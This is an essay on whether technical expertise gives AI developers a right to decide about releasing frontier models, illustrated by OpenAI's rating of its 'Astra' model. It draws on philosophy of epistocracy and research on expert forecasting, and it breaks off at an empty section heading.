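# Technical expertise as a justification for authority over AI

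## The argument from knowledge to authority

People who understand a subject far better than others sometimes claim that their knowledge gives them the right to make binding decisions about it. The idea is at least as old as Plato, and political philosophers still argue over it. In artificial intelligence, it bears on which models companies build, who may use them, and when work on them must stop.

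In August 2026 OpenAI was testing an unreleased model named Astra. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the top level of danger on its own cybersecurity scale. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). In tests against a well-defended browser and operating system, Astra had found previously unknown flaws and turned them into working attacks, one of which ran commands on the host computer as soon as the browser opened a file. OpenAI then decided that its safeguards were good enough for release, and that a small group of testers would get the advanced hacking functions first. The scale and the standard for release come from the company's Preparedness Framework, which Fortune (2026) describes as internal.

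OpenAI built Astra and could presumably withhold it without giving a reason. But owning the model gives the company no obvious right to decide how much risk other people should bear from its release, and the people whose browsers Astra can break into had no say. *Path to Astra* contains no argument for why OpenAI should be the one to decide whether to release the model. A defender would most naturally answer that the company knows more about the model than anyone else. How good a reason that is depends on what one means by "knowing" and "deciding".

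### Terms

Expertise is knowledge or skill in a field well above that of most people, shown by performance and not only by title. Authority is a right to decide for others that gives them a duty to comply. Advice differs because the hearer may weigh it and reject it. Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, separates authority from two things that look like it. Someone who refrains from murder because murder is wrong is not deferring to the law, and neither is someone who complies only to escape punishment. Authority exists when people ought to do something because its holder told them to, at least sometimes even when the holder is mistaken.

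Power is legitimate when it is rightfully held. Many social scientists instead call power legitimate when people accept it, but people can accept power that nobody has a right to hold. The philosopher David Estlund introduced the term epistocracy for a system that distributes political power by knowledge. Technocracy, which overlaps with epistocracy, usually means government by technical specialists, but in a weaker sense it includes arrangements such as a central bank that sets interest rates for an elected government. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a developer is a company that trains frontier models, like OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

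Viehoff uses a less demanding notion of expertise. For him, an expert is anyone who judges a matter more reliably than others do, even if only because they have better access to information. OpenAI's knowledge of Astra, for example, comes partly from skill and partly from having sole access to the model. An outside security researcher might be a better judge of software attacks and still know less about Astra, only because she has not been able to test it. OpenAI would lose that advantage if it let her test the model, so the advantage seems an odd basis for a right to refuse her access.

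### The argument in four steps

Written out, the argument runs as follows.

1. Some decisions have better and worse answers.
2. Some people know the better answers, and most people do not.
3. Those who know should decide.
4. So these people should decide.

Estlund sets out the premises as three "tenets" in *Making truth safe for democracy*, and Lippert-Rasmussen gives a four-step version close to this one in *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012). Estlund's third premise is that knowledge is a strong moral reason for holding power, which other reasons could outweigh. Critics have attacked each premise.

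One can reject the argument by denying that there are better and worse answers. Kenneth Arrow, a founder of social choice theory (the mathematical study of how groups combine preferences), rejected the idea of an objective social good partly because, as Estlund reports, it could justify government by an elite. If votes only express preferences, nobody can be an expert on how to vote. Estlund thinks this is a weak objection to expert rule because it depends on a philosophical position that will always be controversial. Viehoff argues that people who believe no political decision is better than another will struggle to explain why they criticise politicians. Critics of AI companies would have the same difficulty, since anyone who thinks that OpenAI released Astra too early already accepts that some release dates were better than others.

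One can also deny that anybody knows the answers better than anybody else. On Estlund's reading, Socrates held that the wise have a special claim to rule but denied that anyone was wise enough. Whether the denial is plausible depends on the question. Some people clearly know better than the average citizen whether Astra can produce a working attack, but it is much more plausible that nobody knows better whether Astra should go on sale. OpenAI expects its safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants, and warns that they may slow or stop legitimate work, including the work of people defending computer systems. Someone who understands software attacks can estimate how much the safeguards will hinder defenders and how much they will protect against attackers, but that understanding does not settle how much hindrance to accept for a given amount of protection.

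The argument can fail even when each premise looks true on its own. The conclusion does not follow if "know" refers to knowing how software breaks and "decide" refers to deciding who should bear which risks.

Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, disputes the premise that those who know should decide. He calls the step from knowing to ruling the "expert/boss fallacy" and asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Patients defer to doctors, but a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Similarly, one of the world's religions might be true, with all that it implies for politics. If knowledge entitled people to rule, its followers could rule everyone, including people who honestly doubt it. Estlund concludes that a justification for power has to be acceptable to every "qualified" point of view, a class that excludes the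 crazy and the vicious. Viehoff notes that some critics see no principled way to draw that line. He himself rejects expert rule because an expert's orders help only people who can reliably tell that she is the expert.

Jason Brennan tries to defend epistocracy without the contested premise. In a passage that Bryan Caplan quotes in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, Brennan grants that superior knowledge does not justify having any power. He relies instead on an "anti-authority tenet", roughly that incompetent people should not hold power over others. Even if the tenet is right, it only rules out some people and does not establish who should hold power.

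People who know what ought to be done may still not do it. Estlund lists outside pressure, the temptation to favour oneself, and self-deception as possible causes, and sets them aside as problems that good institutions can often contain. They are harder to set aside when the expert is a company that earns money from the product it is judging.

### Where the idea comes from

Plato's version, in *The Republic*, is a story about a ship whose captain is taller and stronger than the crew but a little deaf, with poor sight and little knowledge of navigation. The sailors fight over the helm, though none of them has learned to steer. They insist that nobody can teach it and are ready to cut to pieces anyone who disagrees. They drug the captain, seize the ship, and praise as a pilot whoever helped them do it. They call the true pilot, who has studied the stars and the winds, a good-for-nothing. Socrates,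 who tells the story, blames those who refuse to make use of the philosopher. He adds that the sick should go to the doctor and that the doctor should not have to beg them to come.

The story persuades partly because everyone on board agrees about where the ship is going, so the only open question is one of skill. Plato also needs rulers who are good as well as knowledgeable, and he argues that a true lover of wisdom has little appetite left for money and so could hardly be unjust. Another speaker, Adeimantus, is not convinced. He says that people who lose an argument to Socrates feel like weak draughts players boxed in by a stronger one, with no move left even though they are in the right. He adds that most people who keep up philosophy into their mature years turn out strange, if not utter rogues. His remark about draughts also applies to technical arguments, which a layperson can lose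 while still being right about what to do.

Henri de Saint-Simon, the French social theorist known as the prophet of rule by scientists and industrialists, began with a more cautious proposal in 1803. In *Letters from an Inhabitant of Geneva to His Contemporaries*, he suggests a public subscription in memory of Isaac Newton. Every subscriber would nominate three people in each of seven fields, from mathematics to music, and the twenty-one winners would share the money. He writes that a scientist is a person who predicts, and that scientists earn their reputation only when others verify their predictions. He concedes that they can predict very few things accurately. He also bars the winners from government posts because, he argues, inventors mix sound ideas with false ones and would put both into practice if they could.

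But Saint-Simon tells the poor, too, that power should follow enlightenment, and he blames the famine of the French Revolution on government by people without property. He gives spiritual power to the learned and temporal power to property owners (industrialists take their place only in his later writings), and lets everyone elect the leaders. He first proposed the twenty-one as winners of a prize for people with a record of good predictions. Later in the same pamphlet, he recounts a vision in which God makes them his representatives on earth, as the "Council of Newton", and orders others to treat as an animal anyone who refuses to subscribe.

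In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill argues for elections in which some people have more votes than others. He thinks everyone should have a voice but not an equal one, because the wiser person's opinion is worth more in a joint concern. He admits that nobody can tell which of two individuals is wiser, but he thinks it is possible to tell with large groups. Since England had no reliable general examination, he proposes using occupation as the measure. He writes that an employer is on average more intelligent than a labourer, and that a banker is likely to be more intelligent than a tradesman. Such people might have two or more votes, as might university graduates and members of the professions.

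Mill rejects wealth as a criterion for extra votes and sets two limits. The extra votes must never let the educated outweigh the rest of the community, and the poorest person must be able to earn them in an open examination. Mill's ideal is a group "strong enough to make reason prevail, but not strong enough to prevail against reason". Many interpreters have read the scheme as a temporary step toward equal votes. Miller argues against this reading in *The Place of Plural Voting in Mill's Conception of Representative Government* (2015), and Mill's own words seem to support Miller, since Mill calls equal voting "in principle wrong".

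The engineer William H. Smyth gave the word "technocracy", from the Greek for skill and power, its modern meaning in a series of American articles in 1919. A movement of that name, popular in the United States in the 1930s, wanted engineers and scientists to run the economy in place of politicians and businessmen, and to replace money with units of energy. Because the technocrats based their claim to authority on knowing how machines and industry work, they are much closer to today's AI developers than the people of superior general wisdom whom Plato and Mill had in mind.

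### Three strengths of claim

The weakest claim is that experts should advise, which can be defended without a theory of authority. OpenAI's announcement of 7 August gives an example. Specialists assessed Astra, their assessments went to the company along with its test results, and the company drew the conclusion.

A stronger claim is that experts should decide within a mandate that others have given them. Suppose a legislature wrote a danger threshold into law and set up an agency of security specialists with the power to block any model that crossed it. The specialists would decide, but the duty to obey them would come from the law, which the legislature could change. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a little like this, with written thresholds and people who apply them, except that OpenAI wrote the mandate itself.

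The strongest claim is that experts should decide because of their knowledge. A developer would be making this claim if it told a legislature to stay out of release decisions because only the people who build models understand them. An agency acting under a statute doesn't need to claim this much, because its authority comes from the statute.

Viehoff distinguishes expertise as the basis of a duty to obey from expertise as a qualification for an office whose authority comes from elsewhere. An official with a mandate keeps her authority even if a better candidate was available. If authority came from knowledge, it would pass to whoever knew more, and a developer would have to yield authority over its own model to any outside team that came to understand the model better. Viehoff thinks that in politics expertise normally fails to justify a duty to obey, and that the best argument for giving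 experts a right to office fails along with it. He still sees nothing wrong with voters looking for expertise when they choose representatives.

### Ranking people and judging things

Plato, Saint-Simon and Mill each argue in part that the people who are to obey are unfit to decide. Plato's sailors cannot steer, Saint-Simon says the poor caused a famine, and Mill says labourers are less intelligent than their employers. Brennan's tenet makes the same kind of claim. OpenAI's finding about Astra is different because it concerns a machine.

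A technical claim about a machine doesn't settle who should decide what to do about the machine, and anyone with access and some skill can check the claim, including people who dislike its implications. A scientific theory that ranks people comes much closer to settling who should have power. People who believe the theory have a reason to discount whatever the low-ranked say, including their objections to it, which makes its errors harder to correct.

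In practice, a technical claim easily leads to a claim about people. An engineer may start with "this model is dangerous" and then add "and the public cannot understand why", a judgement about people that her skill with models does not qualify her to make. Both kinds of claim appear in the historical record. American race scientists ranked human beings, while the biologists who worried about recombinant DNA in the 1970s mainly judged laboratory organisms. The founders of scientific management did some of each, measuring work and passing judgement on workers.

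### Seven tests

Philosophers and social scientists have proposed tests for telling a sound claim to authority from an unsound one. The seven below come from several authors, none of whom proposes all of them. A person needs to pass few of these tests to offer advice, but many more to claim a right to decide.

- Track-record test: does the field allow people to learn skill, and has anyone checked these people's judgements against outcomes?
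- Identification test: can outsiders tell who the experts are without being experts themselves?
- Scope test: does the decision turn on what the experts know, or on values and trade-offs outside their field?
- Service test, from the philosopher Joseph Raz: would people act better on their own reasons by following the expert than by judging for themselves?
- Acceptability test, from Estlund: could every reasonable point of view accept the claim that these people should decide?
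- Interest test: would hearers still believe the claim if they knew how far it comes from, and serves, the people it empowers?
- Contestability test: can those affected see the reasons, challenge the decision and withdraw the power?

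## Testing whether the expertise is real

It makes sense to check whether people have the knowledge they claim before asking whether that knowledge gives them a right to decide. Psychologists have studied claims of expertise for decades, often by comparing professionals' predictions with the outcomes.

### When experience produces skill

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agree that an expert's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must have stable links between signs that a person could notice and what happens next, and the person must have learned those links through long practice with quick, clear feedback. The two had expected to disagree. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how professional judgement goes wrong, while Klein had studied fire commanders, who often came up with a workable plan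 without comparing options.

Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, though at first they could not say how. Stock-pickers do not meet the first condition, because a share's price already reflects any public information that would predict it. Firefighters in a skyscraper with unexpected damage to its heat shielding do not meet the second, because they have never met such a fire. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, so he spread the disease and his predictions came true.

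An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether she meets the conditions. Kahneman once assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, and he stayed confident in his judgements even after results from the officer school had shown them to be nearly worthless. Skill also tends to be uneven. Auditors, for example, can be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the rule. They add that both professionals and observers find it hard to see where the skill ends.

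People who build AI models get quick feedback on some questions. A model solves a new problem or it doesn't, and Astra's attack on the browser either ran commands on the host computer or failed to. They get much less feedback on how a model affects jobs, elections or crime. Changes in these take years to appear and have many other causes, and each release happens only once. The two conditions therefore give reason to expect developers to be skilled at the first kind of question, but no particular reason to expect it at the second. Some developers are also likely to miss the difference. Kahneman makes a similar point about finance professionals and intelligence analysts, whose success with short-term questions makes them overconfident about long-term ones.

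The two conditions apply only to intuition. Someone who forecasts from statistics or an explicit model isn't relying on trained recognition, so her forecasts could be good even in a field where intuition is worthless. The only way to find out is to compare her forecasts with what happens.

### Tetlock's forecasters

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began scoring political experts' forecasts in the 1980s. David Epstein reports in *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019) that Tetlock collected 82,361 probability estimates over twenty years from 284 experts, who averaged more than twelve years of experience. A typical question offered three outcomes, such as a government losing ground, holding its position or gaining at the next election. Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that Tetlock scored the answers on calibration and discrimination. Experts were well calibrated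 if, for example, events they gave a 10% chance happened about 10% of the time. They discriminated well if they gave high probabilities to things that happened and low ones to things that did not.

Tetlock then compared the experts' forecasts with those of two crude methods, a "chimp" that gave each outcome an equal chance and a simple rule that predicted more of the same. Gardner and Tetlock (2011) report in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* that the average expert did slightly better than the chimp and slightly worse than the rule. According to Epstein, about 15% of the events that experts called impossible or nearly impossible happened, and more than a quarter of the events they called certain did not.

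Experts' style of thinking affected the accuracy of their forecasts, while years of experience and working within their own specialty made little difference. Tetlock found that experts he called foxes, who drew on many ideas and often changed their minds, forecast better than those he called hedgehogs, who applied one big idea to everything. Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* adds that hedgehogs forecast worse inside their own fields than outside them.

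Collins points out that the experts did far better than a group of Berkeley undergraduates, so it is wrong to cite these results, as people sometimes do, to show that experts know nothing. Gardner and Tetlock think that knowledge stops helping much at about the level of an attentive reader of a good newspaper, and that doctorates and professorships add almost nothing after that. If they are right, it is harder to claim authority over a political question because of a doctorate.

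In Econlib's *Tackling Tetlock* (2005), the economist Bryan Caplan objects that Tetlock left out questions that experts would have found too easy. On his reading, the results show only that experts are overconfident about questions their field has not settled. That seems right, and it is a good reason to keep trusting textbooks. It is a weaker reason to trust experts on AI, because disputes over who should decide mostly arise when the answer itself is contested.

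Kahneman and Klein concluded from Tetlock's results that long-term political forecasting is "simply impossible", but some people are good at it over shorter periods. American intelligence agencies sponsored a series of forecasting tournaments from 2011, and the organisers identified a group of unusually accurate people by their scores rather than their credentials. They called them superforecasters. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026), superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could at 60 days.

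### The record of AI forecasts

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because software would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) lists his prediction as missed. Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had been thinking only of reading scans, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He knew a great deal about how well software would come to recognise images, but the demand for radiologists also depends on regulators, insurers and radiologists' other work, which his career had given him no practice at predicting.

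Hinton expected too much too soon, but in recent years experts have more often underestimated how fast AI would progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran a tournament with 169 superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. The institute has since scored their forecasts on the 38 questions with known answers, in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* An AI system reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The experts had given this an 8.6% chance of happening by 2025, and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across four measures of AI progress, the experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

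The experts did better on the AI questions, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Individuals in both groups were less accurate than the same kind of simple rule that beat Tetlock's experts. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology. The median expert expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

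The institute now runs a standing panel of AI experts. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Karger, Murphy and colleagues (2025) found that the great majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were warning about. In spring 2026, the institute asked how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The record was then an hour and a half, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that an Anthropic model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. The same experts forecast that artificial general intelligence, which the institute defines as AI that outperforms top professionals at nearly all non-physical work, would arrive in 2050.

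AI researchers as a whole have also begun to expect advanced AI sooner. When the research group AI Impacts surveyed them in 2023, they gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in its 2022 survey. But they gave even odds that every occupation could be fully automated only by 2116. These dates are 69 years apart, though they should be close together, since occupations seem to consist of tasks. The forecasts probably do not reflect much skill if a change of wording moves them by that much.

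Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with AI progress over the previous eighteen months. Superforecasters and the general public were furthest off, and AI experts also underestimated the pace. Company leaders mostly overestimated it slightly, and Todd thinks that anyone who read their "six months" as six to eighteen would have done well. This counts in the developers' favour, but it covers a short period and mainly concerns what the models can do, where one would expect the people who build them to have an advantage.

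Experts have a much shorter record of predicting AI's social effects, and success on the narrower questions does not seem to carry over. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between how accurate people were on the short-term questions and how likely they thought a catastrophe was by 2100. Even a perfect record of predicting benchmarks might not have given an outsider any reason to prefer a forecaster's view of the danger.

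Deciding whether to release a model also requires an unusual kind of forecast, which compares what will happen if the model is released with what will happen if it isn't. Only one of the two outcomes can ever be observed. AI systems now do well at ordinary forecasting, and one won a major public tournament in September 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that researchers still think AI systems do worse than the best humans on "what if" questions. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, proposes that people should refrain from deferring to an AI system outside the domain in which it has been validated. The same rule would be sensible for human experts.

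### How an outsider can tell

A person who needs an expert usually can't check the expert's work, or she wouldn't need one. The philosopher Alvin Goldman, in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), asks how she could still choose between two experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments that each expert gives, and how well each answers the other
- how many other experts agree with each
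- what people who assess experts think of them, including the credentials they have awarded
- each expert's interests and biases
- each expert's track record.

Goldman acknowledges that the arguments are a risky guide, since the better debater may not be the better scientist. Confidence adds to the risk. In a Knowledge at Wharton interview, *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock says that the media seek out pundits who sound certain, and that these pundits forecast worse on average than those who hedge.

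Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of the five. A layperson who cannot follow the calculations behind an eclipse prediction can still see whether the eclipse happens. Claims about what a model can do can often be checked in the same way. If a developer says its model can break into a browser, an outside tester with access can test whether it can. A claim that society will have adapted to the model in ten years can also be checked eventually, but too late to help anyone decide whether to believe it now.

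Elizabeth Anderson argues in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011) that people with an ordinary education and web access can judge experts well enough. They can look up whether someone has a relevant degree and publishes research in the field. They can look for signs of dishonesty, such as undisclosed conflicts of interest, and of irresponsibility, such as repeating a claim after others have refuted it. Then they can check whether the qualified people agree. Anderson tries this on global warming and finds it easy. She thinks that when people get climate science wrong, it is usually not because they are unable to tell who is trustworthy.

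Climate science is a favourable case because the qualified people mostly agree, whereas on AI they don't. Karger and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts. Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, the highest award in computer science, and hold opposite views about whether AI threatens humanity. Many of the best-qualified people also work for developers or own shares in them, so a layperson who followed Anderson's advice about conflicts of interest would have to discount a large part of the field. Her method would probably still protect people from cranks, but they could not use it to decide whether to believe Hinton or LeCun.

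### What agreement is worth

Agreement among experts is the evidence people cite most easily, and it is easy to overcount. Suppose an expert answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, whichever answer is right. She is then four times as likely to say a model is dangerous when it is as when it isn't (0.8 divided by 0.2). If she says it is dangerous, the odds that it is should be multiplied by four, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio.

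A listener who starts at even odds moves to 4 to 1 after hearing one expert. If two more experts look at the evidence independently and agree, the odds become 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1, a probability of over 98%. If the other two only repeat what the first one said, the odds stay at 4 to 1, or 80%.

Most real cases fall somewhere in between. If the second and third experts each copy the first expert half the time and otherwise judge for themselves, each will agree with a true claim 90% of the time and with a false one 60% of the time, so each multiplies the odds by only 1.5. The total comes to 9 to 1, which means that copying half the time has removed most of the value of the extra opinions.

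The same goes for an open letter about AI. Its signatories often work together, read the same papers, and see who else has signed before they add their names. Five hundred signatures from such a group might be little better evidence than a handful of independent opinions. A reader would learn more from a few people who had reached the same view in different fields or at rival companies, especially if it went against their interests. It would also help to know how many people declined to sign, a number these letters don't usually include.

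Pooling opinions can still help. In the 2022 tournament, taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over the typical individual. Pooling works when people's errors cancel out. It does little to correct an error that everyone shares, and most of the forecasters underestimated AI progress.

### How much evidence is enough

A decision can depend on values even when experts have real skill and outsiders know it. Alexander Stern's *The Technocrat's Dilemma* (The New Atlantis, 2022) quotes President Kennedy saying in 1962 that most of the country's problems were technical and administrative and "beyond the comprehension of most men". Stern replies that a policy always rests partly on values, which science cannot supply. A defender of expert authority might accept this and answer that experts should at least have the last word on the facts, but the problem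 of inductive risk makes even that difficult.

Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists make value judgements in the course of doing science. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. In Rudner's example, we would want to be much surer that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

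Suppose two experts agree that releasing a certain model carries a 1% chance of serious harm, and that waiting until it is safe would mean a loss of 1 unit. They disagree only about how bad the harm would be. The first puts it at 50 units. The expected harm from release is 1% of 50, or 0.5, which is less than the loss from waiting, so she releases the model. The second puts it at 200 units, which makes the expected harm 2, so he waits. She would accept a risk of up to 2%, and he would accept only up to 0.5%. More research on the model might change the 1%, but it would not settle whose figure for the harm to use.

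Developers often face this problem. When OpenAI announced only that it could not rule out the top danger level for Astra, it had in effect decided that missing a dangerous model would be worse than raising a false alarm. That decision seems right, but it doesn't show whether Astra had reached that level.

Richard Jeffrey offered the best-known reply in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). He argued that scientists can report how probable each hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and let other people decide what to do. In the example, both experts would report 1%, and somebody with the authority to weigh harms against delays would make the decision. Jeffrey added that scientists could hardly do otherwise, since people will use the same result for many decisions with different stakes.

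Rudner anticipated this reply. He wrote that reporting a probability of 1% means accepting the hypothesis that it is 1%, and the scientist still has to decide whether she has enough evidence for that. Jeffrey could fairly respond that having a degree of belief isn't the same as accepting a hypothesis about it. Heather Douglas makes Rudner's objection harder to answer in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) by looking at what scientists do before they have a number to report. One of her cases is a study of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat liver at different times counted different numbers of tumours, because some slides were borderline. A pathologist deciding whether to count a borderline slide as a tumour risks either raising a false alarm about dioxin or missing a real danger.

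Testing an AI model involves similar choices. Someone has to decide whether an attack that worked only after a hint from the tester counts as a success, and how many failed attempts are enough to conclude that the model can't do it. A cautious tester and a relaxed one could watch the same model and honestly report risks of 2% and 0.5%. If the harm is 100 units and the harm from delay is 1, the 2% estimate favors waiting, while the 0.5% estimate favors release.

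Jeffrey's proposal still seems worth following. Testers can publish their rules for borderline cases and say how much the result would change under different rules. Whoever makes the decision could then see that a reported 1% could be anywhere from 0.5% to 2%, and could ask for the cautious figure if the harm would fall on people who had no say. But this works only if the testers disclose their choices. If a developer tests its own model, sets its own threshold, and publishes only the conclusion, nobody else is in a position to ask for the cautious figure.

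## Testing whether expertise gives a right to decide

Even if a group of people has a proven record of knowing more than everyone else about some question, others have no duty to obey the group unless something connects its knowledge to that duty. Most proposals for this connection focus on the people who would have to obey rather than on the experts.

### Could everyone accept it?

David Estlund made his charge of an expert/boss fallacy in a debate with Bryan Caplan at Cato Unbound, an online magazine. He argued that if economists should get more votes because they know best about policy, then Catholics should rule if Catholicism is true.

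Estlund requires a justification for power to be acceptable to every qualified point of view, and a view can be wrong and still qualify. He counts atheists' views as qualified even if the pope has direct knowledge of God's will, but not the views of people who think their race should rule the others.

This makes the test hard for experts to pass, because their critics only need to find a doubt that a reasonable person could have, without showing that the experts are wrong. Estlund's example is a plan to give college graduates more votes. American graduates were once overwhelmingly white, male, wealthy and Christian, and a narrow outlook might have harmed their judgement as much as their education improved it. Caplan had corrected his research for race, class, gender and religion, but Estlund answers that graduates might share some other bias that nobody has thought of yet. One could suspect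 the same of the people who train frontier models, even after allowing for the shares they own.

But people can easily suspect a bias that nobody can name, and the philosopher Yuval Eylon objected that they could suspect majorities of it too. In *Reply to Commentators*, Estlund (2009) answers that majority rule singles nobody out, because everyone has one vote and who ends up in the majority depends on how people use it. Anyone defending a law that gives some people extra votes has to answer the question "why them and not me?" Estlund also points to the literacy tests that American states used to keep black people from voting. He thinks such a test would be wrong even if it had no measurable effect by race, class, gender or religion, and he can't explain why unless suspicions of unnamed biases count. He admits that he has no further argument on this point. He also concedes to another critic,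 David Enoch, that he has no general account of which views qualify and little positive argument for the requirement beyond treating it as an extension of religious toleration.

Those are large gaps. But anyone who thinks it is wrong to impose a true religion by law already accepts something like the requirement, and it is hard to see why the requirement would apply only to religion.

Estlund still thinks knowledge matters in politics, because if fairness were all that mattered, a country could choose its laws by tossing a coin. He compares democracy to trial by jury. A jailer has a duty not to free a convicted prisoner even if the jury was wrong, partly because trials tend to reach the right verdict and people with very different views can agree that they do. Expert witnesses can greatly influence a trial, but they don't vote on the verdict.

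Jason Brennan's anti-authority tenet avoids the expert/boss charge because it only keeps incompetent people out of power. *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011) defends it by arguing that people subject to power have a right to have competent people exercise it competently. A defendant could fairly complain about a jury that slept through the evidence, and Brennan thinks citizens can make a similar complaint about voters who know nothing about politics. He would therefore restrict the vote to people with enough political competence. He grants that this seems to violate Estlund's requirement, but he thinks universal suffrage is more unjust.

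If Brennan is right that both systems wrong somebody, failing Estlund's test is not enough to rule a system out. But a country that followed Brennan would need somebody to write an exam in competence. Estlund's point about literacy tests, published before Brennan's article, applies directly to that exam. Bhatia (2020), in *Rethinking the Epistemic Case against Epistocracy*, adds that excluding people as incompetent devalues them and so damages public discussion. Brennan's principle also gives technical experts little support. If incompetence disqualifies people from power, a developer with no skill at predicting how its models will affect jobs or elections is unfit to decide questions that depend on those effects.

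Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *Estlund on Epistocracy* that Estlund's requirement leaves room for milder forms of epistocracy, such as extra votes. But Estlund's question to Eylon seems to apply to extra votes too, since a person with one vote can ask it about a neighbour with two. The question has less force against forms of epistocracy that don't compare citizens.

Lippert-Rasmussen's own reason for doubting that greater expertise always justifies authority is that the choice of who decides can change which options are available. Suppose a town has to save water in a drought. A board of engineers can order only measures it can enforce, and the best of those would save 60 units. Residents deciding at a public meeting can also choose measures that depend on willing cooperation, and the best of these would save 100. If the residents choose badly and settle for a measure that saves 80,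 they still save more than the board does with its best option.

### Does obeying help the person who obeys?

Viehoff thinks the only plausible case for obeying experts is that it helps the people who obey, an idea he takes from Joseph Raz. He sees no argument that experts deserve obedience as a mark of respect, since one could honour them just as well with a trophy.

Raz's "normal justification thesis", set out in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), holds that one person normally has authority over another if the second would act better on the reasons she already has by following the first person's directives than by working things out for herself. Suppose a woman who runs a hospital's computers gets 60% of her security decisions right on her own and would get 75% right by following a government agency. The agency passes the test, so she should follow it even when it seems mistaken to her.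 If she overruled it whenever she disagreed, she would be back to relying on her own judgement.

A colleague who gets 80% right on his own would do worse by obeying, so the agency has no authority over him on this subject. It might still have authority over him on fire safety, about which he knows nothing. Raz accepts that authority varies like this, and says an expert pharmacologist may not be subject to the government's authority on the safety of drugs. But whoever decides whether to release an AI model decides for everybody, including the people who know better.

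The colleague may still have a reason to follow the agency if the hospital's computers are safe only when everyone installs the same fix. But the agency's authority then comes from everyone following it, and a less expert agency might serve just as well.

In a later essay, Raz adds an independence condition, which limits authority to matters where getting the answer right is more important than deciding for oneself. For example, a matchmaker with an excellent record has no authority over whom people marry. It is unclear how far this condition applies in politics. A community might care more about choosing its own way of using AI in schools than about choosing the best way, but it would be strange to care more about deciding for itself than about being right when the question is whether a model can break into a hospital's computer systems.

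Viehoff builds his objection to expert rule from a theory close to Raz's. If a person follows orders to make up for her own unreliable judgement, she has to be reliable at recognising whose orders to follow. Suppose the hospital manager hears from two agencies that both claim to be expert. One is right 75% of the time and the other 30%, and she isn't sure which is which. If she picks the more reliable one half the time, she will be right 52.5% of the time (half of 75 plus half of 30), which is worse than the 60% she managed alone. She gains from obeying only if she picks the more reliable agency more than two-thirds of the time.

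She may well manage that, because people can often judge results they could not produce themselves. As Viehoff says, people who can't make shoes can tell whether shoes fit. But laws tell people what to do all things considered, which takes moral judgement. He thinks there is no comparable check on moral experts, because the only way to tell whether someone has judged a moral question well is to judge it oneself. People with different moral views will therefore recognise different experts, so no single expert will have authority over them all.

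A society might get round this by telling people to obey anyone with a certain mark, such as a degree, without asking them to judge expertise. Children benefit from their parents' knowledge in a similar way, by obeying them just because they are parents. Viehoff expects this to fail in politics. Authority brings money and respect, so people with no expertise will work to acquire the mark. Those who obey won't be able to correct for this, because they never knew what the mark was for, and those in power will have little reason to tell them.

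Viehoff's argument still leaves experts with a good deal of authority. Suppose a passenger on a plane has a heart attack, and a doctor who cannot perform the treatment himself tells another passenger how to do it. His instructions bind her because she already had a duty to help and he knows how. Viehoff allows that a government's chief scientist could have similar authority if citizens have democratically taken on a duty to limit the spread of a disease and following her orders is the best way to fulfil it. By the same reasoning, a security team could give binding orders about how to contain a dangerous AI model once a legitimate body had decided to contain it.

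### Where the acceptance comes from

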